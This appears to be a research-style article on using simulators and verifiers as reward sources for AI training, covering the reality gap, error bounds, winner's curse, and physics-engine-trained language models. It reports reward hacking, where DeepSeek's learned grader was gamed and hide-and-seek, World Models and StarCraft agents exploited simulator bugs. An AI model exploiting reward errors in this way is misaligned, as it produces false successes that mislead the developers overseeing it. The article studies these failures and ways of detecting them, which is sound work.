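# Simulators as judges of AI: what a reward computed from an approximation of reality can and cannot verify

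## What it means for a simulator to judge an AI

A simulator is a program that computes what would happen next in some part of the world, given a state and an action. Engineers have long used simulators of aircraft, cars and power plants to test designs before building them. AI developers also use simulators for training. An AI system acts inside the simulator, the simulator computes the outcome, and a training procedure adjusts the system to succeed more often. Success depends on the simulator's output and need not involve any measurement of the real world.

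However, every simulator of the physical or economic world is an approximation. It scores some results as successes that would be failures in reality, and training can make an AI system very good at producing those results.

### Reinforcement learning and verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the system receives information about the current state, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it picks actions, usually a neural network, is its policy. Training changes the network so that the policy collects more reward over a whole sequence of steps. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of robots trained in simulation, give the standard formula for the quantity that training tries to increase. In simplified notation:

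J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is an average over chance events, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula has no term for what the designer wanted, so training favors an action that earns a high reward even if it doesn't serve the task's purpose.

Language models can learn the same way when a program can check their answers. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the program that checks the answers is called the verifier. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. For mathematics problems, a fixed rule compared the final result with the known one. For programming problems, the verifier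 ran the model's code against a set of test cases. The training procedure then computed a weight for each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, and it made answers with positive weights more likely. During training, the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Suppose a passing answer earns 1, a failing one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 pass. Each passing answer then gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. A wrong answer that passes the check gets the same +1.7 as a right one. For this reason, Guo and colleagues avoided using a second neural network to grade reasoning problems. They had observed that during large-scale training the policy finds ways to raise such a grader's score without doing better work, a failure known as reward hacking. They list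 a reliable verifier as essential to the method, and briefly mention that chemical or biological reagents might one day provide the check.

### Exact and approximate verifiers

The rules of the board game Go determine which moves are legal and who has won. A program that contains those rules reproduces the game exactly, with no approximation error, so a win in the program is a win in Go.

Proof checkers come close to the same standard. Lean is a programming language for mathematics, and its core, the kernel, checks that a finished proof follows from the axioms. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was trained to write proofs in Lean. The state lists the facts established so far and the goals still open. An action is a "tactic," a short command that moves the proof forward, such as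 letting p be the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, the first step of a well-known proof that there are infinitely many primes. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score higher.

Even Lean's check guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement as someone wrote it in Lean. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can redefine the natural numbers and then prove something that merely looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. An expert still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the mathematical claim. A mismatch would matter a great deal to someone who wanted the original theorem, but it mattered little for AlphaProof's training. A language model had translated about a million problems into some 80 million formal ones, and a mistranslated problem was still a valid exercise.

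MuJoCo, a physics engine, is an approximate verifier. It computes how bodies move and collide, and it lets solid objects sink into each other slightly to keep its equations well behaved. This does no harm in many tasks. But when a robot has to push a tightly fitting part into a hole, a soft contact model can let the part slide into place where the real one would jam, as Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team (2026) points out in *Physical AI*. The policy then receives a reward for an insertion that would fail in reality.

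Finance has its own version of this in market replay, where a simulator plays back the orders traders placed on some past day and the policy under training adds its own. A large purchase can use up the cheapest offers in the simulated market and raise the price the policy pays, but the recorded orders that follow don't change, because the traders who placed them never saw the purchase. *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) argues that replay is highly realistic if the policy's orders are small. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) compares replay with a market of artificial traders, who do react to the policy's orders, though it is unclear whether they react as real traders would.

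How much does an imperfect verifier hurt? Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added errors to the rewards of a small language model learning to write short programs. With error rates up to 20%, its average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the error-free run, and at 30% within about two, although their confidence intervals allow for larger losses. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task whose true reward they could compute exactly, trained against seven kinds of degraded verifier, and had the exact one score every attempt. Noise diluted the learning, and errors that left the ranking of attempts intact did no harm. (They count code among the fields with exact verifiers, which is generous: a program can pass every test and fail on an input that nobody tried.)

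*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. It also shows that developers need separate audits of correctness to detect the wrong answers that the verifier accepts, because what they can observe during training is in general not enough.

These results are compatible, and simulators look closer to the bad case. A physics engine with too much friction has it on every trial, so its errors do not average out. A policy that succeeds undeservedly because of those errors can do so again each time it repeats the same behavior.

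### Why developers simulate anyway

The particle physicist Kyle Cranmer said in a panel discussion that reinforcement learning works well where trials are fast and essentially free, as in Go, but that even a harmless experiment on a physical system takes time and money (Harris, 2025, *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*). Simulators bring some of the same advantages to physical tasks. Current simulators run thousands of simulated robots at once on graphics processors. *Physical AI* cites speedups of 100 to 1,000 times over older software, enough to train a four-legged robot to walk in minutes.

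Safety is the other major reason to use a simulator. Another member of the panel, Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, works on an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, where a person adjusts the magnets that keep the protons on course. A policy could in principle learn that job by experience, but one mistake could send the protons into the wall and melt the beam pipe. Some events are impossible to stage. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) gives the example of a nuclear plant's full-scale containment building failing catastrophically. A simulator can produce such an event on demand and repeat it with one detail changed.

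The measurements that could show the simulator to be wrong are scarcest where real trials are most dangerous or most rare.

### Where a simulator can be wrong

The reality gap, or sim-to-real gap, is the difference between how a policy performs in the simulator and how it performs in the world. Aljalbout and colleagues call this difference the performance gap and use "reality gap" for the mismatches that cause it. They list dozens of these mismatches, most of which apply well beyond robots.

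Many simulation errors come from simplified physical laws. Most robot simulators treat limbs as perfectly rigid, though real limbs bend and vibrate under load. Few model how the battery's voltage drops when the motors draw a lot of current, so a real robot is weaker than its simulated copy when it needs the most strength. Simulators model contact even less accurately. Real surfaces deform, stick and slip, but simulators commonly replace this with a few touching points and a simple friction rule.

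A simulator may use the right physical laws but the wrong values for friction, mass or air resistance. These can be hard to measure, and some of them drift as parts wear or warm up.

Simulators also introduce error by advancing in small time steps, whereas physical laws describe continuous change. For example, the energy of a weight on a frictionless spring should stay constant, but Euler's method, the simplest stepping scheme, multiplies it at every step by 1 + (ωh)², where h is the time step and ω is the spring's natural frequency in radians per second. With ωh = 0.01, the error is one part in ten thousand per step. After 10,000 steps, or about sixteen swings, the simulated weight has 2.7 times its initial energy, and a policy rewarded for throwing it high would be rewarded for energy that the stepping scheme added.

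Simulated sensors are another weak point. Many simulators add the same bell-curve noise to every measurement, but real depth cameras fail to detect shiny surfaces altogether, and their errors depend on distance, lighting and motion.

The simulator may also omit situations, such as untidy rooms or unfamiliar objects, so a policy trained in it never encounters them. Learned simulators replace hand-written equations with neural networks fitted to recorded data, and that data can have gaps too. Recordings of people demonstrating a task contain few failures, so a network fitted to them tends, according to *Physical AI*, to predict that actions succeed. Such errors are also harder to trace because they are spread across the network's weights rather than in one wrong parameter.

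People are hard to simulate because they respond to what the AI does. Robot simulators usually represent them as figures with preset motions and a few basic reactions, which a policy can learn to exploit. Market replay is more limited still, because the recorded orders don't respond to the AI's trades at all.

Finally, the test of success can itself be wrong. *Physical AI* describes a check that counts an insertion as successful once the part reaches the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. Better physics alone would not fix this check, because it measures depth and not whether the part holds.

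Simulator exploitation means that a policy gains reward through any of these errors, so that its success does not occur in reality. It requires no intent or understanding of the flaw, because training favors whatever scores well.

### Two checks on a simulator

Engineers who rely on simulations distinguish verification from validation, and they use these terms differently from machine learning researchers. Verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly. Validation checks whether those equations, with their parameters, describe the real thing, and it requires measurements. Oberkampf and colleagues quote the engineer Patrick Roache: "Verification deals with mathematics; validation deals with physics." A simulator can therefore pass every verification test and still be a poor verifier for an AI, because its equations or parameters may not match reality.

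With a time step ten times smaller, the spring's false energy gain over the same sixteen swings falls from about 170% to about 10%, which is how an engineer would recognize a numerical error. A real spring also loses energy to friction, and if the equations omit friction, no time step will correct the omission. NASA (2026) likewise states in its handbook for models and simulations that a converged numerical solution is not guaranteed to be accurate. The handbook also recommends verifying first. Otherwise an engineer may mistake a programming error for an error in the physics, or miss both errors because they cancel.

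*Physical AI* recommends a mathematical check that takes little compute. It replays a sample of successful behaviors with smaller time steps or slightly altered contact settings and discards those that stop working. This catches successes that depend on numerical artifacts, but a behavior that works only because the simulator omits a physical law may well pass.

Validation also has limits. Engineers often calibrate a simulator by tuning its parameters until its output matches measurements, and those measurements cannot then serve as independent evidence that the tuned simulator is accurate. No number of successful comparisons can prove a model correct for all conditions, so Oberkampf and colleagues distinguish a validation domain, the range of conditions in which computed and measured results have agreed, from an application domain, the range in which somebody wants predictions. In most engineering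 design, the validation domain covers the application domain. The two overlap only in part for a new car body in a crash or a probe entering another planet's atmosphere, and for some high-consequence systems they do not overlap at all.

This scheme is harder to apply in reinforcement learning, because the engineer no longer chooses all the conditions. The policy's actions determine which states the simulator must compute, and training moves the policy toward states with high reward. For example, a simulator validated on ordinary walking may end up scoring a gait that no one has measured.

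### Stand-ins and sandboxes

How much a simulator's errors matter also depends on whether the developer intends to keep the policy trained in it or only the training method. Nan Jiang (2025), in *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, recalls suggesting a simulator for a project on wireless networks. A collaborator objected that modeling how the beams reflect would be a huge research project in itself. The collaborator had in mind what Jiang calls a "digital twin," a close replica of one real system, in which developers train the policy they will deploy, while Jiang wanted a "vibe simulator," a crude and fast sandbox for finding out whether the method of collecting data, training and evaluation works at all. Developers can discard the policy trained in a vibe simulator and then apply the tested method to data from the real system.

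Standard research benchmarks belong with the sandboxes, since nobody expects a policy trained on a benchmark's simulated pendulum to control a physical one. MuJoCo can serve in either role, so a high score in it may be evidence about a robot or only about a training algorithm. Jiang thinks researchers often don't make clear which role they mean, and traces several disputes to this, including whether a game-playing program cheats if it resets the game to an earlier position. Resetting is legitimate if the real system will also be a faithful simulator, but not if it is something like a power grid, which can't be reset.

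A reward from a simulator is useful only if success in simulation tends to predict success in reality. For walking robots, self-driving cars, trading strategies, and new materials and proteins, people have recorded both simulated and real outcomes. How much do these outcomes differ, and what about the simulator, the task or the validation explains the difference? The question is harder in physics. A simulator built on accepted laws will score a claim that contradicts them as an error, even when the claim is true. What could such a simulator have established about the orbit of Mercury, which Newton's laws did not quite fit, or about the muon, a heavy relative of the electron whose magnetism physicists have measured in search of new laws?

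## How small simulator errors become large reward errors

A simulator can be almost right at every step and still produce a badly wrong reward, for two reasons. First, errors accumulate, because training runs the simulator for hundreds or thousands of steps in a row and each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction. Second, training selects the behaviors with the highest scores, and a behavior can score high because it is good or because the simulator errs in its favor.

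### Errors that accumulate

The standard result on how simulator errors accumulate is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It compares how the same policy performs in reality and in a simulator that gives the right rewards but slightly wrong probabilities for the next state. The lemma measures the error in those probabilities by total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to make the simulator's predictions match reality. If a robot slips on 3% of its steps in reality and on 2% in the simulator, and nothing else differs, the total variation is 0.01.

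Let ε be the largest total variation for any state and action, let each reward lie between 0 and R, and let γ again be the discount on later rewards. The value V of a policy is its expected discounted total reward. Then

|V(real) − V(simulated)| ≤ γεR / (1 − γ)²

The proof is short. A state's value is the reward now plus γ times the average value of the next state. Call the largest gap between real and simulated values, over all states, Δ. The next state may itself have a wrong value, which adds at most γΔ to the gap. The simulator may also give the next states the wrong probabilities. No value is below 0 or above R/(1 − γ), so moving a share ε of the probability from the best state to the worst changes the average by at most εR/(1 − γ). Together:

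Δ ≤ γΔ + γεR / (1 − γ)

Solving for Δ gives the lemma. The denominator is squared because about 1/(1 − γ) steps count toward the total, and a mistake at each can change future reward by up to R/(1 − γ).

With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100, and an ε of 0.001 allows an error of 9.9. The policy that is best in the simulator may fall up to 19.8 short of the true best policy, because the simulator may undervalue the true best by 9.9 and overvalue another by 9.9. At ε = 0.01, the bound is useless because it allows an error of 99 out of 100.

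Some of this pessimism comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the argument charges the simulator a fresh ε at every step, even for probability that it has already misplaced. They track what the simulator and reality still agree on, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ of the probability after t steps. For ε = 0.001 that is 90% after 100 steps and half after about 690. The exact worst case, when the rewards are right, is

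R / (1 − γ) − R / (1 − γ(1 − ε))

This bound gives 9.0 instead of 9.9 for ε = 0.001, and 49.7 instead of 99 for ε = 0.01. Lobel and Parr also give an example that reaches the bound. In reality, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but in the simulator, each step has a probability ε of moving permanently to a state with no reward. The lemma covers overestimates as well as underestimates, so a simulator that omits a real one-in-a-thousand chance per step of an unrecoverable fall can overstate a policy's value by the same 9 points.

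### Why practice is often better than the worst case

Few simulators are wrong in the most damaging way possible, because that would require every error to swap a very good future for a very bad one. Most errors swap one future for a similar one, and some don't affect the reward at all. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly but values every policy correctly. An error that raises every policy's score equally also doesn't change which policy scores highest.

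Simulator errors also matter only in the states a policy visits, so a driving simulator that gets ice wrong can still judge a policy that never meets ice. Dann and colleagues prove a version of the lemma that uses the average error over the states a policy visits instead of the largest error anywhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) has a similar version that counts visits inside the simulator, which a developer can observe without running the policy in the real world.

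But training changes which situations the policy encounters. Suppose a simulator has an error of 0.1 in a few situations and none elsewhere, and that a policy spends 1% of its time in those situations. The average error is 0.001, and the lemma allows a gap of 9.9. If the errors raise the simulated reward, training will move the policy toward those situations. A policy that spends all its time there has an ε of 0.1, for which the exact worst case is 91 out of 100. The simulator hasn't changed, and a developer who validated it only on the first policy's behavior would have measured an error of 0.001.

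Total variation is also a poor measure of a physics engine's error. If a simulated foot always lands a tenth of a millimeter from where the real one lands, the two predictions share no outcome, so the total variation is 1 and the lemma allows any error. Dann and colleagues therefore also use the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far probability has to move to turn one prediction into the other. Their bound then includes a constant L, the most that a policy's value can change per unit of distance between states. L is modest if nearby states have similar futures, but very large for a robot stepping near the edge of a stair, where a few millimeters determine whether it stands or falls.

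### Picking the winner

Even when a simulator is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero over all candidates, the candidate with the highest score tends to be one whose error was favorable. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the winning bid averaged $10.01.

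Suppose a developer scores 1,000 candidate policies or designs in a simulator and keeps the best. The candidates' true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the simulator adds an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the winning score averages 1.41 × 3.24, or about 4.6. Because quality and error have the same distribution, each accounts for half of the winning score on average, so a developer who takes the score at face value expects a quality of about 4.6 but gets about 2.3.

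That is still much better than a random pick, which would average 0, though worse than the 3.2 that an exact simulator would have found. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula. If true quality accounts for a share h² of the variance in scores, the winner's score overstates its quality by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and κ is the average maximum of that many standard draws (3.24 for 1,000). If the errors are three times as spread out as quality, h² is 0.1, and the winner scores about 10.2 with a true quality of about 1.0. A developer who knows h² can multiply every score by it and get an honest estimate. This doesn't improve the choice, because shrinking all the scores by the same factor leaves the same candidate in first place.

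Searching through more candidates raises the winner's true quality, but it also widens the gap between that quality and the winner's score. With a million candidates, the winning score is about 6.9 and the true quality is about 3.4. Investors face the same problem when they simulate many trading strategies on past data, called backtesting, and keep the one with the best result.

A verifier that only accepts or rejects has this problem too, even with a single candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a change that makes a system worse by one unit, measured with noise of standard deviation one, and a rule that accepts any change with a positive measured effect. Although the measurement is unbiased, the harmful change passes about 16% of the time. When it passes, the noise raises its measured effect by 1.53 units on average, so it looks like an improvement of about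 half a unit.

### When selection gains nothing

Errors that follow a bell curve are fairly benign because they quickly become rarer as they get larger. In the example above, a score of 4.6 is about 200 times as likely to come from 2.3 of quality and 2.3 of error as from average quality and an error of 4.6. A very high score is therefore good evidence of quality.

The result is different when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. When a sum of such values is very large, the reason is usually one enormous term. Suppose one candidate in a hundred triggers a bug in the simulator. Half of these bugs add more than 20 points to the score, and a tenth add more than 100. Among 1,000 candidates, about ten will trigger a bug, and the one whose bug adds the most points will nearly always win. Because the size of the bug is unrelated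 to quality, the winner's expected quality is close to 0, about what the developer would get by choosing at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general form of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the expected quality of the selected candidates falls back to the population average as the score required for selection rises.

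In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyze how the winner's true quality changes as the number of candidates grows, assuming that true quality has an upper limit. With bell-curve errors, the winner's quality keeps rising toward that limit. With errors from the Laplace distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails, it levels off below the limit. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average, so if selection helps at first, past some point more searching makes the result worse. In their numerical experiments, quality declined in this way within 512 candidates for each of the four heaviest-tailed error distributions.

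Even errors that follow a bell curve can be harmful if they are largest for the worst candidates. The highest scores then come mostly from those candidates, and Gui and colleagues show that the top-scoring candidate can be worse than one picked at random. This seems to be a danger for simulators, since a bizarre design is more likely than a conventional one to fall outside the conditions in which the simulator has been validated. Good average accuracy offers little protection. When the top scorer is chosen from 64 candidates, it comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time, and an error confined to that 1% barely affects an average over all candidates.

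Two studies suggest that heavy-tailed errors are uncommon in neural networks that grade text. Gui and colleagues examined real language model answers scored by such networks and found few cases in which more candidates made the results worse, all of them in code generation. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two such networks looked mostly light-tailed, though they doubt that error and quality are independent in practice. Heavy-tailed errors may well be more common in physics engines, because a numerical instability like the one that fed energy into the simulated spring can produce errors with no natural limit.

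Capping the reward prevents enormous errors, but most rewarded attempts can still be false successes. Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If one attempt in a thousand truly succeeds, and one in a hundred fails but passes because of a simulator error, then ten out of every eleven rewarded attempts are false successes.

Another common safeguard, especially for language models, is to penalize policies that stray far from the model's original behavior. Kwa and colleagues prove that the usual form of this penalty can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. A policy can behave as before almost all the time but very rarely take an action with a huge mistaken reward, which can make its average reward arbitrarily high while the penalty stays close to zero. Choosing the best of n answers is less vulnerable. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under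 Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the reward obtained this way grows only as a power of log n.

### Policies that found the errors

Unlike drawing 1,000 independent candidates, reinforcement learning starts each round from what was rewarded in the last one. It can therefore find errors that random sampling would almost never hit.

The best-known example is OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, reported in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Two teams trained in the MuJoCo physics engine, in an arena with walls, ramps and boxes that the players could move and lock in place. At each step the hiders received 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The reward had no term for using the objects. The hiders learned to build shelters out of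 boxes, and the seekers then learned to climb in over ramps. After about 110 million games, the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena before building their shelters.

The researchers expected the contest to end there. But after 380 million games, the seekers were moving a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp onto the box, and riding the box to the shelter. The simulator let players move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so a player who held the box while standing on it moved the box too. A real person standing on a crate can't move it this way because they have nothing outside it to push against. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

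*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their developers, describes two more exploits from the same project. In an early version, the arena had no boundary, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. Later, hiders found that they could force a ramp through the wall and out of the game by pushing it into a corner at the right angle. The ramp trick used an error in the contact physics, while the surfing came from a careless rule about how players move. Both worked repeatedly. A developer who had inspected the players after 110 million games would have seen no surfing.

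A policy can also exploit errors in a learned simulator. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained neural networks on 10,000 recordings of random play in a version of the video game Doom where the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters. They then trained small policies entirely inside the networks' predictions, rewarding them for each time step survived, up to 2,100. Some of the resulting policies moved in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, but those movements had no such effect in the actual game.

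Ha and Schmidhuber could measure the gap exactly because the actual game was also a program. They varied the simulator's "temperature," which controls the randomness in each predicted state, and trained a policy at each setting.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned simulator | Average score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
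| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, so the policy earned a nearly perfect score without learning anything and then did slightly worse than random play in the actual game. (Learned simulators of walking robots can similarly never predict a fall.) Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the simulator's errors harder to exploit. The policy that did best in the actual game had scored less than half the maximum in the simulator where it was trained. Too much randomness made the simulated game so hard that the policy learned less.

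Some exploits don't involve physics. In a project based on the strategy game StarCraft II, the rewards rose steadily and the researchers took this for progress. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that when his team watched the games, they saw the trained units running out of the area where the training program controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle well.

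Dharna and colleagues chose their cases for being surprising, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often exploitation happens. It does show that researchers tend to discover exploitation by looking at the behavior, since the reward hadn't indicated a problem.

### Training the simulator against its exploiters

Developers usually fit a learned simulator by minimizing its average prediction error on recorded data. Dann and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target, because a simulator can be right 99% of the time and wrong about one transition that a policy learns to visit again and again. They propose choosing the simulator that minimizes the gap for whichever policy has the largest gap:

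minimize over simulators, the maximum over policies, of |V(real) − V(simulated)|

To avoid searching through all policies for the worst one, Dann and colleagues turn the search into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. They train a policy in the real environment and give it a reward at each step equal to the distance between what happened and what the simulator predicted. The largest total reward this policy can get, multiplied by γL, is an upper limit on the gap for every policy. They call this a duality, but the theorem proves only the upper limit. A policy can collect many prediction errors and still have a small gap if the errors cancel or don't matter.

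The method is a loop that starts with the current policy acting in the real environment. A second network, the critic, learns to distinguish the real next states from the simulated ones, and the simulator learns to reduce the difference. The policy then trains to reach states where the critic still finds a large difference, and the loop repeats with the new data. In practice the policy also receives some reward for the task itself. Otherwise it might seek out states that no useful policy needs the simulator to predict, such as the chaotic thrashing of a robot that has already fallen over.

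The guarantee is that for every policy under consideration,

|V(real) − V(simulated)| ≤ γLκ × (simulator's remaining error + critic's error)

Here κ measures coverage. It is the smallest number for which every policy's discounted visits to any state-action pair are at most κ times that pair's share of the training data. If some policy can reach a pair with no data, κ is infinite and the guarantee is void. Even with ideal data, κ is at least 1/(1 − γ), the total of a policy's discounted visits, which is 100 for γ = 0.99. L must also be finite, and the paper's derivation of it assumes that small differences between states don't grow too fast, which is doubtful for robots that stumble and collide. Another theorem shows that the loop converges, but it assumes convexity, which holds for probability distributions but generally not for neural network weights.

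The experiments are encouraging within these limits. On five simulated machines, Dann and colleagues reduced the prediction error in hard regions, such as contact with the ground, by factors of 1.55 to 2.20. The comparison simulator received only the initial data, which underrepresented those regions, so the new data alone probably explains part of the gain. For a pendulum, the error in the hard regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081 while the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, a trade the method is designed to make.

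In a second test, Dann and colleagues gave each approach a million steps in the real environment to build a simulator, then trained new policies entirely inside it. Policies trained in the new method's simulator came close to the best possible performance on all four tasks. Those trained in the comparison simulator, whose data came from a policy that only pursued the task's reward, failed on three. The choice of data seems to explain much of the difference, because the researchers fitted the final simulator in the conventional way to the data the error-seeking policy had collected.

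The "real environment" in these tests was MuJoCo, itself a simulator, so the policies have not been tested in the physical world. To apply the method to a real machine, a developer would have to run the machine repeatedly and deliberately in the conditions where the simulator is most wrong. That is practical for a toy pendulum, but avoiding such trials is a main reason to build a simulator of a car or a power plant.

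## Language models trained on a physics engine's answers

A language model can learn from a physics engine without controlling anything inside it. The engine computes what happens in a scene, a program turns the scene into a word problem, and the model earns a reward if its answer matches the engine's. Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues call their version Sim2Reason in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026). They built it because physics questions with known answers are scarce. By their count, science made up less than 1% of the 800,000 question-and-answer pairs DeepSeek used for R1.

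The model reads a paragraph of text and writes an answer, and training adjusts its weights according to whether the final number was close enough. The model never observes a simulation. Carnegie Mellon University announced the project in bolder terms. *CMU Researchers Train AI To Learn From Simulations* (Lindahl, 2026) quotes Deepak Pathak, one of the researchers, describing it as "letting models learn directly from the laws of nature through simulation."

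### From a random scene to a question

Sim2Reason describes scenes in a small language with three levels. A body is a single object, such as a block or a pulley, with parameters such as its mass. An entity is a group of bodies joined in a way that makes physical sense, such as two blocks on opposite faces of a movable wedge with a string between them. A scene consists of randomly chosen entities joined at marked connection points. Each body comes with a piece of MuJoCo code and a sentence of English, so assembling a scene produces both a runnable simulation and the text of a question. The language varies only what matters to the physics, which includes a hanging block's mass but usually not the length of the string over a pulley.

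MuJoCo then runs the scene and records quantities such as each body's velocity, momentum and energy, and the tension in each string. The researchers extended the engine to cover Newtonian gravity, objects that lose mass (such as a rocket burning fuel), and collisions with a chosen bounciness.

In some scenes, a block runs into a pulley or slides off the end of a plane partway through. Everything after that depends on an event that the question doesn't mention, so an answer taken from that part of the recording would belong to a different problem. To catch this, the program slides a window along the recorded acceleration and cuts the recording where any reading in the window lies at least five standard deviations from the window's mean.

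The program picks a body, a quantity and a moment from what remains, and writes one of three types of question. A numeric question might ask for the velocity of block A after 3 seconds. A reverse question gives that velocity and asks for a hidden parameter, such as the block's mass. A symbolic question replaces the numbers with letters and asks for a formula. The main training runs used only numeric questions.

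A model can sometimes reach the right number by a wrong method, such as treating a block and the movable wedge beneath it as a single lump. To find questions that allow this, the program removes one entity at a time, or replaces a joint with a rigid connection, and simulates the scene again. If the answer stays the same in any of these altered scenes, the program discards the question. This removes about 15% of questions.

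### What a 5% tolerance lets through

An answer earns a reward only if it lies within 5% of MuJoCo's value. As in DeepSeek's training, the procedure compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. It replaces questions on which all the answers earned about the same reward, because the model can't learn from them.

Prabhudesai and colleagues chose the 5% tolerance to allow for MuJoCo's numerical approximations, but it also accepts some answers based on wrong physics. The schoolbook formula for a pendulum's period assumes small swings, but its result is within 5% of the true period for swings of up to about 50° from the vertical. Answers for Mercury's speed or its distance from the Sun would pass whether they were computed from Newton's law of gravity or Einstein's. For values near zero, a relative tolerance is too strict. If a block has slowed to 0.01 m/s, an answer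 must be within 0.0005 m/s of the simulated value, so a small numerical error in MuJoCo could make the correct answer fail.

Even so, this design leaves much less room for simulator exploitation than OpenAI's hide-and-seek did. The program fixes the scene and computes the answer before the model writes anything, so the model can't act on the simulation to trigger its errors. A model could still learn a systematic error in MuJoCo, but only by predicting it from the text. If MuJoCo's answer is badly wrong, probably none of the model's attempts will match it, and the procedure will replace the question.

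### Results on exam questions

The researchers trained four sizes of Alibaba's open language model Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. Training took 200 steps of 32 questions each, or about 6,400 questions. They also trained a newer model, Qwen3-30B, for half as many steps, because training on its long answers took a lot of compute. They tested the models mainly on 77 mechanics questions from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for high school students, and also on 512 questions from an Indian physics textbook.

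| Model | MuJoCo questions, before → after | Textbook, before → after | Olympiad, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.8% → 12.5% | 31.9% → 39.5% | 5.7% → 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% → 16.3% | 44.5% → 46.3% | 10.7% → 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.0% → 17.0% | 49.3% → 51.7% | 16.1% → 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.9% → 21.9% | 50.6% → 53.9% | 19.8% → 25.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.8% → 17.4% | 53.9% → 59.0% | 35.6% → 40.0% |

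The 32-billion-parameter model's Olympiad gain amounts to about four of the 77 questions. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of about five points, although some of that error cancels in the comparison because the model answered the same questions before and after training. One gain of this size could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for gains in all five models. The largest improvement came on mechanics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, where the same model rose from 34.4% to 52.3%.

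Filtering out the shortcut questions seems to have helped a lot. The smallest model scored 13.2% on the Olympiad questions with the filter and only 7.1% without it. Training on symbolic questions brought the model to 7.5%, and training on reverse questions barely helped.

Some of the gain may not be specific to physics. The 32-billion-parameter model also improved on a standard set of mathematics problems, from 78.4% to 82.8%. Two other research groups had trained the same Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems alone, and their models, DAPO and LIMO, scored 24.7% and 25.5% on the Olympiad questions. The model trained on the physics engine's answers did no better, at 25.2%. Prabhudesai and colleagues report the DAPO and LIMO scores but compare them with the 40.0% of Qwen3-30B, which was a much stronger model to begin with.

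In a more closely matched comparison, the smallest model scored 10.0% on Olympiad questions after training on 17,000 mathematics problems and 13.2% after training on about 1,000 simulated physics questions. The gap is two or three questions, and the model scored only 10.4% after training on a mixture of both datasets. Training with the simulator's reward probably improves multi-step calculation in general and also teaches some physics.

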